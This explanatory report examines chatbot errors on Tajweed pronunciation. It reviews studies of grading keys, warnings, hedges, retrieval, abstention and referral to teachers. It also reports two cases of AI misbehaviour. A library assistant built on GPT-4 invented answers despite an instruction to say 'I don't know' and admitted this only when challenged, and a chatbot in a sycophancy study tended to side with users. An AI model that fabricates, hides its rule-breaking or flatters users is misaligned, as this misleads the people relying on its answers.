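#### When the key has a gap

A grader can also make the opposite mistake and trust an incomplete key. In their main experiment, Shah and colleagues gave models descriptions of both the old standard and its replacement, then added an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force because an entry was missing. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

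| Model | Descriptions only | With the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all but Gemma, but false alarms also returned.

An answer key that listed the six merging letters but left out the two-word condition could also lead a grader to accept *duyyā*, which it would otherwise have rejected. The key for each question should therefore give the correct pronunciation, the condition that decides it, any accepted variants and the most likely wrong answer.

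The teachers should also grade a random sample of the answers themselves. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports that a human reviewer agreed with a model grader in all 50 sampled cases. By the formula above, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 6%.

### When the graders agree and are wrong

High agreement between raters shows that they applied the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. In the study of hedging by Sadi and colleagues, the two raters had a kappa of 0.853 for correctness, even though both had mistaken requests for clarification for wrong answers in all 19 such replies that they both scored. The team found the mistake only when it compared the marks with the written rules.

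Reviewing only disputed questions would miss mistakes that the models share with the reference answer. Gaben and colleagues chose questions for expert review partly because leading models scored badly on them or two model graders disagreed. If the reference answer contained the same mistake as the models, the models would score well and the graders would agree, so neither criterion would select the question.

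Models can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Six programs written by AI coding agents for Al Mdfaa and colleagues agreed with each other but contradicted the human key on five of the 162 marked items. Four of the five involved the same spelling rule, and in each the key accepted a form that the programs flagged as a mistake. The programs' agreement could not show whether they or the key was right, because the key followed a convention that they could not infer from the text.

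Two Tajweed teachers who trained under the same master could share a mistaken reason or both be unaware of the same variant. The organisers should check some of the marks the two teachers agree on against the manual, and ask a third teacher from a different line of transmission to grade a sample.

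## Whether warnings help users

Most learners see a short notice in the chat window but never a hallucination rate. El Ganadi recorded the wording of these notices on several chatbots in March 2026, partly from their Italian versions. ChatGPT's notice translates as "ChatGPT may make errors", and Claude's as "Claude is an AI and may make errors". Fanar, a Qatari chatbot designed mainly for Arabic, displayed "Fanar answers may not be accurate" and advised users to verify important information. None of the notices contained the word "hallucination".

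An earlier notice was slightly more specific. The experimental warning in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), modelled on the one ChatGPT carried in September 2023, mentioned inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts".

These notices are true, but they are the same for every answer. A learner who gets the wrong pronunciation *duyyā* sees the same notice as one who gets the right pronunciation of *fa-man yaʿmal*.

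### A notice and a flag compared

A notice on every chatbot answer may remind people that errors happen, but it gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a randomly chosen answer has a 10% chance of being wrong with or without the notice.

Now suppose the chatbot puts a flag on only some answers. It marks 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

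| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Flagged answers are wrong 40% of the time, compared with about 5% for unflagged ones. A reader who checks the 150 flagged answers will find 60 errors, but would find only about 15 in 150 answers chosen at random. Most flagged answers are still right, so a flag is a reason to check an answer rather than reject it.

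This flag has an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, so a flag this good is realistic. The hedges that models write unprompted are much weaker signals of error. If the rates Sadi and colleagues measured applied to these 1,000 answers, a hedged answer would be wrong about 20% of the time and an unhedged one about 9%.

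A stricter flag catches more errors but also marks more correct answers. In an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a model that is wrong 25% of the time must discard over half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. To achieve the same error rate among unmarked answers, a flag would also have to mark over half of the correct ones.

### What general notices change

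A general warning can still make people read more critically. Nahar and colleagues showed 419 people 18 answers each, of which six were correct, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one set, the correct answer was "white", the subtle fabrication was a pale violet and the obvious one was neon green. About half the participants saw the warning on every answer.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
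|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle errors that people rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious errors that people rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning helped people notice errors without making them doubt the correct answers. Because it was identical on all 18 answers, the improvement must have come from what the participants already knew. The researchers left out obscure topics and note that motivation to look for errors helps only people with enough ability or prior knowledge to find them. A learner who has never heard *qinwān* has nothing to compare *qiwwān* with, so the same warning would probably help much less. Even in this experiment, people who saw the warning missed about two-thirds of the subtle errors. They were also just as willing to like or share false answers as people who saw no warning.

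*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested whether a warning changes how people use an AI's answer. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw a standing disclaimer, others saw highlighting on words the model was unsure of, and others got advice that implied an answer without stating it.

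All three methods could reduce reliance on bad advice, but they generally reduced reliance on good advice too. The disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the jar questions. Bo and colleagues chose questions that people could reason about and excluded facts that a person either knows or doesn't, so the study did not cover facts like the pronunciation of *dunyā*.

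A warning can also change people's opinion of a chatbot without making its advice much less persuasive. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to take their side. A banner that disclosed only that it was an AI had no significant effect on how they saw it. Banners that disclosed its tendency to agree lowered trust in its moral judgement by only 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. This is only indirect evidence about hallucination, because agreeing with a user about a dilemma is a different fault from stating a false rule.

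### Hedges on particular answers

A hedge can single out a particular answer, which a general notice can't. In the most detailed test, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table shows the percentage of questions each group got right.

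| | No AI answers | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| AI was right | 77.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| AI was wrong | 64.7 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI answers.

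The hedges appeared at random on both right and wrong answers, so participants could not use them to identify the errors. They seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Random hedges did well here partly because half the AI's answers were wrong. Within each group, Kim and colleagues also compared hedged answers with unhedged ones. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 when the AI was right. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and people reacted in the same way, adding that hedge to an answer at random would change their accuracy by

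0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7 ≈ −9 points

The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a loss of about two points. If the hedges instead followed the flag in the earlier example, the gains and losses would roughly cancel with either wording. These figures are rough because people might well react differently to a more accurate system, but they show why a hedge that helps users of an unreliable chatbot could harm users of a reliable one.

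#### The choice of words

Small changes in an answer's wording can have large effects on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these rates for different opening phrases.

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

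People relied on answers worded "I would answer it's" more often than on those worded "I'm pretty sure it's", even though the first phrase expresses no particular confidence. A developer who wants a phrase to make readers 80% confident would have to test it on readers, because its literal meaning is a poor guide to how confident they will be.

#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Ideally, a chatbot would sound unsure only when it was likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what this would achieve using data from an experiment in which they showed people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. They analysed only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability.

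In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know the right one. Recognising the doubt might be enough for someone learning to recite, because they can leave the word for the next lesson.

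#### Percentages and labels

A chatbot could also display its confidence separately from the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American chatbot users one conversation each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw the chatbot's confidence labelled as high or low, some saw it given as 85% or 30%, and others saw sources or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people judged the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether its answer was right.

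People interpret confidence percentages differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. A user who took "85%" on the answer about *dunyā* as the share that was accurate would think most of the answer was fine. That is true of its individual statements, but it would not help the user with the pronunciation.

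The interviewees would forgive an AI for being unsure of a right answer, but not for being confident in a wrong one. One said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

### What warnings cost

People tend to stop noticing a message they see constantly. This *habituation* is an obvious risk for a notice that never changes, but the evidence from chatbots is limited. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate how much disclaimers influenced them. On texts about AI, a banner at the top scored 3.11 out of 5, and Todkar suggests people had learned to ignore such banners. But texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12 on the same question, so the ratings are hard to interpret. A short survey also can't show what happens after months of use. The experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues have the same limitation, and their warnings may have worked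 partly because they were new.

Todkar also found that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one trusted the information more because of it. A learner who reads "may make errors" could similarly assume that a company so open about mistakes must have fixed the serious ones.

#### Distrust of right answers

Warnings can make people reject correct information. A survey experiment with British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found that people judged an article less accurate when it was labeled as AI-generated. The label did not address whether the article was true.

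A flag on a correct answer about *dunyā* could likewise strengthen the doubts of a learner who knows the merging letters but not the exception, and so cause the mistake it is meant to prevent.

Warnings may also make people less willing to use a system. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their willingness to use the system from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.25 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges. The impersonal hedges, which did less to correct people's mistakes, caused no such drop. A company that chose its wording by what users liked could therefore end up with the less effective hedges.

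#### The implied truth effect

Selective warnings can also mislead users. When some false news headlines carry a warning, readers tend to find the headlines without one more believable, including false ones that nobody has checked. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect*. If a chatbot flags only some answers, a learner may similarly assume that an unflagged answer has passed a check.

A study of labels on AI-generated images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found a similar effect. The labels showed how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it was true. Yet people who saw them became more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled images made by people, and less likely to believe true claims beside labelled AI images.

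It is less clear that the effect occurs with chatbots. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a system that sometimes refused to answer with one that never did. The 599 participants did not rate the answers of the system that sometimes refused as more accurate. This is only a partial test, because a refusal, unlike a flag, leaves the reader no answer to compare.

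The results of Kim and colleagues can also be used to test whether hedging some answers makes the others more convincing. If it does, then when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who saw hedges on other answers should have done worse than the group that never saw any. The group without hedges got 33.0% of these questions right, compared with 32.8% for people who saw impersonal hedges and 43.6% for those who saw first-person hedges. These results show no sign of the effect, although one participant did describe reasoning that way: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

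Warnings can also discourage checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking the model's uncertainty word by word made people agree with it more often. Marking uncertainty about the relations in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They appear to have relied on the marks instead of looking for evidence themselves.

### Warnings tied to a field

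A warning can also depend on the subject of the question. Medical disclaimers are the best-known example, and they have become rare. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

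| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also varied widely between developers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, never did. The count leaves out advice to see a doctor, which many patients would find more useful than a statement about the model's qualifications. The researchers reached the models through programming interfaces, so the results don't cover notices on the chatbots' own websites.

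The frequency of disclaimers did not closely match the risk to the patient. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. In a separate test with medical images, the models that made more accurate diagnoses included fewer disclaimers. Developers may have removed warnings as their models improved, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish the cause.

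Such warnings may also be less necessary in medicine than in a smaller field. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. A beginner in Tajweed may not know that the rules have exceptions, let alone that a chatbot might miss them.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in the earlier example are about recitation, and 20 of those are wrong. A warning on all 50 would be as informative as the flag, because 40% of them would be wrong. A developer would need to know the error rate for recitation to justify such a warning, and a general hallucination score does not provide that.

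### When the model is certain

A warning triggered by low model confidence cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence. For example, if a model gives a 95% probability to the wrong answer about *dunyā* and the warning appears only below 80%, the learner sees no warning.

Such errors can make the flag useless in one field even if it works well overall. Suppose a chatbot gets half of 1,000 questions about exception words wrong. If the flag still caught 60% of the errors and also flagged 10% of the right answers, 31% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, not 5%. If the model's confidence in its mistakes were so high that the flag caught only 10% of them, half the flagged answers and half the unflagged ones would be wrong. The learner would gain nothing from the flag but might still trust *qiwwān* more because it was unflagged.

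A warning tied to the field avoids this problem, because the chatbot only has to recognise that the question is about recitation. The table compares constructed examples of the three kinds of warning.

| Warning | When it appears | If the model is certain of *duyyā* |
|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot may make errors." | On every answer | It appears, but gives no reason to doubt this answer in particular |
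| "I'm not sure the n merges inside a word." | When the model has doubts and expresses them | It does not appear |
| "Chatbots often miss exceptions to Tajweed rules." | On every answer about recitation | It appears, and the learner knows to look for an exception |

The hedge is the most useful of the three when it appears and concerns the right point, because it shows the learner exactly what to check. But it can also concern the wrong point. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, repeated its mistake in the caveat when it advised checking "the exact 8 conditions" of a contract that has six.

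The field warning is also easy to ignore for someone who asks a chatbot only about recitation, because it appears on every answer they see, just as a general notice would. More specific wording might help. A warning such as "An n merges only into the next word" would still appear on right and wrong answers alike, but a learner could use it to check *dunyā* or *qinwān* without knowing how certain the model was.

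## Cited sources, abstention and referral to a teacher

A warning may make a learner careful about *qinwān*, but it doesn't supply the pronunciation. A chatbot could instead look up the rule and cite its source. In *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of texts for passages related to the question, and the model uses those passages to write its answer.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program turns each verse of the Quran into a list of numbers, so that verses with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the question and gives the model the five closest verses. For a question about *dunyā*, the program would need to search a collection of Tajweed manuals instead.

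### Where retrieval can fail

Retrieval programs usually divide books into short passages, and even a good manual may list the six merging letters in one passage and give the exception in another. A question about an n before y closely matches the list, so the program may find only that passage. The model may then misapply the rule while citing a reliable source for it.

A general description can also mislead. *A computational system to handle the orthographic layer of tajwid* (2025) correctly describes Tajweed as including rules for how sounds adapt to their surroundings, both within words and across word boundaries, but merging applies only across word boundaries. A model given this description and the list of letters could wrongly merge the n in *dunyā*.

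Ideally, the model would abstain when the passages don't settle the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o, often gave a wrong answer instead. But the models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, so a chatbot that always declined to answer them would lose many right answers.

Joren and colleagues also had a model judge whether passages contained enough information to answer a question, and it was right in 93% of 115 test cases. However, their definition requires only that a passage support a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. The list of merging letters supports the answer "the n merges", so it could count as enough information.

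The program may also find a manual for another reading. A page on Khalaf's transmission would correctly omit the hum in *fa-man yaʿmal*, but a student of Hafs needs the hum. Even two sources on Hafs can differ. Abdelfttah and colleagues list two possible vowels in the word for "weakness" in chapter 30, so it can be read as *ḍaʿf* or *ḍuʿf*.

Finally, the model can misread a suitable passage. Bhatia and colleagues asked a small model when the time for the dawn prayer begins. The correct answer was "true dawn", but even with retrieved verses the model equated dawn with sunrise, which usually comes more than an hour later. Simpson and colleagues tested models that had the full text of a law but still misapplied its exceptions.

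### How much retrieval helps

Retrieval improves accuracy. Bhatia and colleagues tested it on 3,810 short Arabic and English questions about Islam. Fanar-2-27B, a Qatari model, answered 48.7% correctly without searching, 51.5% after one search, and 57.3% when it could search repeatedly, read particular verses and revise its answer. A language model marked the answers, and its marks matched human marks only 79% of the time, so the gain from a single search is uncertain.

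Repeated searching raised a smaller model's average time per answer from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds. A model that searches repeatedly could find the exception for *dunyā*, but only if something in the first results led it to look for one.

#### Fanar-Sadiq

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts questions about Islam into nine types and uses a different tool for each. One tool copies verses exactly from a database. Another calculates inheritance shares by fixed rules and shows the results side by side where schools of law disagree.

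Fanar-Sadiq scored 65.4% on the questions that Bhatia and colleagues wrote, compared with 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.2% for GPT-5. But it scored 72.2% on multiple-choice questions about inheritance, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.5%. Abbas and colleagues suggest that Fanar-Sadiq sometimes calculated the shares correctly but picked the wrong option.

None of the nine types covers recitation, so a question about *dunyā* would go to a tool built for something else. But Tajweed would suit a fixed-rule tool like the inheritance calculator. A chatbot could take the pronunciation from a program like the one by Abdelfttah and colleagues and show the Hafs and Khalaf versions side by side. The program would have to check where words end, which Basharat and Amin's did not.

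People used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times in less than a year, and *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports that the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline have adopted it. Users liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated. These ratings measure satisfaction more than accuracy, since a lay user could easily like a wrong answer.

#### Usul.ai

Usul.ai searches large digital libraries of Islamic texts before it answers. In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, a blog post published by the Berlin research institute ZMO, Holm compared it with three general chatbots on three questions and scored each answer from 0 to 3.

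| | May non-Muslims drink alcohol? | Do Hanafi rulings bind all Muslims? | Is "Seek knowledge even unto China" authentic? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usul.ai | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral's Le Chat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Three questions and one grader are too few to rank the systems, but the comparison shows that a citation may prove little. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both cited *al-Mughnī*, a legal work by Ibn Qudāma, but ChatGPT concluded that non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country may drink alcohol under certain conditions, while DeepSeek concluded that they may not.

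#### A customised library assistant

El Ganadi studied a library project in Palermo that built an assistant, Amin al-Maktaba, from GPT-4. Its developers gave it a selected collection of Islamic scholarship and instructed it to reply "I don't know" when it lacked information. In tests from 2024, it still often invented answers, and it acknowledged breaking the instruction only after a user pointed this out. Its translations of technical terms in Islamic law were also unreliable.

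In a separate test, models had to choose subject headings from a fixed list. One model put a passage that mentioned Abū Bakr, ʿUmar and ʿAlī, three of the first four caliphs, under a heading for Christians living in Muslim lands. Restricting the model to real, approved headings did not prevent this mistake. El Ganadi presents these as individual cases, not error rates, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

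### Whether readers check the sources

A citation protects readers only if someone checks it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate answers that had zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant web pages, while others were drawn at random from other participants' questions.

People trusted answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, although relevant citations raised trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Hovering over the citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so they may have read a source for even fewer answers.

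Organisations can also fail to check quotations. In *AI has 'revolutionised' Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?*, Imran reports that the Muslim Council of Britain published a sermon with an invented quotation labelled as verse 33:10 of the Quran. Its apology appeared to concede that AI was involved. Anyone could have seen the mistake by looking up the verse.

A chatbot can make checking easier by quoting the passage that answers the question. For *dunyā*, that would be the couplet in which al-Jamzūrī gives the exception and uses this word. With only a link to a whole manual, the learner would have to find the couplet.

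### Declining to answer

A chatbot can abstain if it can't find a passage that settles the question. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues) tests whether models abstain when they are likely to be wrong about Islamic law. It uses FiqhQA, a set of 120 questions in Arabic and English, with separate answers for the four main Sunni schools. One is about holding a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, which only two of the four schools prescribe.

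The abstention test used a tenth of the questions, giving 48 answers per model in each language. A basic prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt and threatened it with jail for a mistake. A strict prompt added that the user would be imprisoned and fined too.

| Model | Language | Prompt | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | Basic | 90% | 9% | 1% |
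| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | Basic | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | English | Basic | 0% | 56% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Arabic | Strict | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| Fanar | English | Basic | 25% | 27% | 48% |
| Fanar | English | Strict | 4% | 42% | 54% |

The published figures are approximate, so some rows don't add up to 100%. Two of the figures for right answers, 32% and 27%, are what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

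Under the strict prompt, Fanar declined 84% of the questions in Arabic but only 4% in English. In English, it declined less often under the strict prompt than under the basic one. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they show that a strict instruction can have unpredictable effects.

#### The cost of abstaining

Gemini's abstentions in Arabic prevented many errors but also many useful answers. On the full test, without an instruction to abstain, it got 26% of the Arabic questions fully right, 51% partly right and 23% wrong. Under the basic prompt, it got 9% right and 1% wrong.

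Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L and an abstention earns 0. If partly right answers are worth nothing, the two policies score the same when

26 − 23L = 9 − L

so L ≈ 0.77, and abstaining is better if an error costs more than that. If partly right answers are as good as right ones, the equation becomes 77 − 23L = 9 − L, and an error must cost more than about 3.1 points. The comparison is rough because the abstention test used fewer questions and may have marked partly right answers differently.

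The value of a partly right answer depends on how the learner uses it. A learner who applies the list of merging letters without the exception will pronounce *fa-man yaʿmal* correctly but *dunyā* incorrectly.

Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable. On the Arabic questions from Bhatia and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer 61.5%, yet 59% of the answers it gave were wrong. ALLaM-7B declined only 4.4%, and 55% of its answers were wrong. Fanar-2-27B declined 30.3%, and 31% of its answers were wrong.

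Better retrieval can reduce the number of questions a chatbot has to decline. Bhatia and colleagues examined 36 cases in which a single search had failed but repeated searching produced a right answer. With the single search, the model had given no answer in 24 cases and a wrong answer in 12.

A chatbot can also abstain only on the part it can't support. For example, it could answer, "A vowelless n usually merges into a following y. I don't know whether it does so inside a single word." The learner then has the general rule and knows what to ask a teacher.

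### What a teacher can verify

When a student recites, the teacher compares the sound with what they learned from their own teacher. A teacher who grants a student an *ijāza*, a licence to teach, vouches for that student's recitation, and the chain of names shows who vouched for the teacher.

El Ganadi describes a similar chain, the list of people who passed on a hadith, as the opposite of a black box because others can inspect where the report came from. A citation can show where a sentence in a chatbot's answer came from, and a licence shows where a person's pronunciation came from, although the licence can't prove that every teacher in the chain passed on every detail correctly.

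A teacher can also correct mistakes that the student doesn't know to ask about. If a student says *qiwwān* while reading 6:99, the teacher will correct it at once. A text-only chatbot cannot hear whether the n was clear or how long the hum lasted.

Some software can assess recitation from audio. Shaiakhmetov and Cankurt (2025), in *Evaluation of the Pronunciation of Tajweed Rules Based on DNN*, trained a model on more than 1,500 recordings and reported 97.0% accuracy in classifying concealment. Abdelfttah and colleagues' system did much worse on a concealed n, but the two studies used different measures. A result for one rule in a set of recordings doesn't show that software could replace a teacher across the whole Quran.

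In *Cabaran Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) dan Kesannya Terhadap Qiraat Al-Qur'an*, a Malay-language review of 23 sources, Abdelgelil, Tahir and Bidin (2025) note that the recitation app Tarteel supports only Hafs and cannot verify a chain of teachers. They warn that automatic feedback without a teacher may give students false confidence, and recommend using such apps alongside lessons. They acknowledge that the apps are especially useful to students without direct access to a teacher.

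### Learners without a teacher

Telling people to ask a teacher is poor advice if they can't reach one. Shaiakhmetov and Cankurt note that the limited availability of qualified instructors restricts traditional teaching, and cost can be a barrier too. Imran interviewed a Londoner who began using Tarteel as a student during the first Covid-19 lockdown, when in-person lessons had stopped and online ones were expensive. A hospital administrator in Leeds usually put religious questions to ChatGPT because he didn't want to pester an imam.

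For these learners, a mostly right answer may be better than none. Someone who has never studied Tajweed will probably pronounce every vowelless n plainly, which is correct before only six of the 28 consonants. If they learn the merging rule without its exception, they will recite many phrases better and mispronounce only four words and a few fixed places, such as the opening of chapter 68.

For a learner who asks only about *dunyā*, the wrong answer is worse than none, because they would otherwise have pronounced a plain n, which is correct. Merging the n to say *duyyā* may also be more serious than leaving out a required merging, since it may count as a clear mistake, while the omission is only a hidden one.

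Rafaqat Rashid, academic director of an Islamic education centre in Bradford, told Imran that ChatGPT does its job well 80% to 90% of the time and then makes "a really crazy mistake". In the centre's tests on interpreting the Quran and classical texts, however, the error rate reached 50%. A learner who has found a chatbot reliable for everyday tasks may therefore trust it too much on a specialist question.

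A chatbot can also refer these learners to a recording. For *qinwān*, it could suggest playing a trained Hafs reciter's recording of verse 6:99 and listening for a plain n before the w. The recording can't correct learners' own pronunciation, but it lets them compare the chatbot's explanation with the sound of the word.
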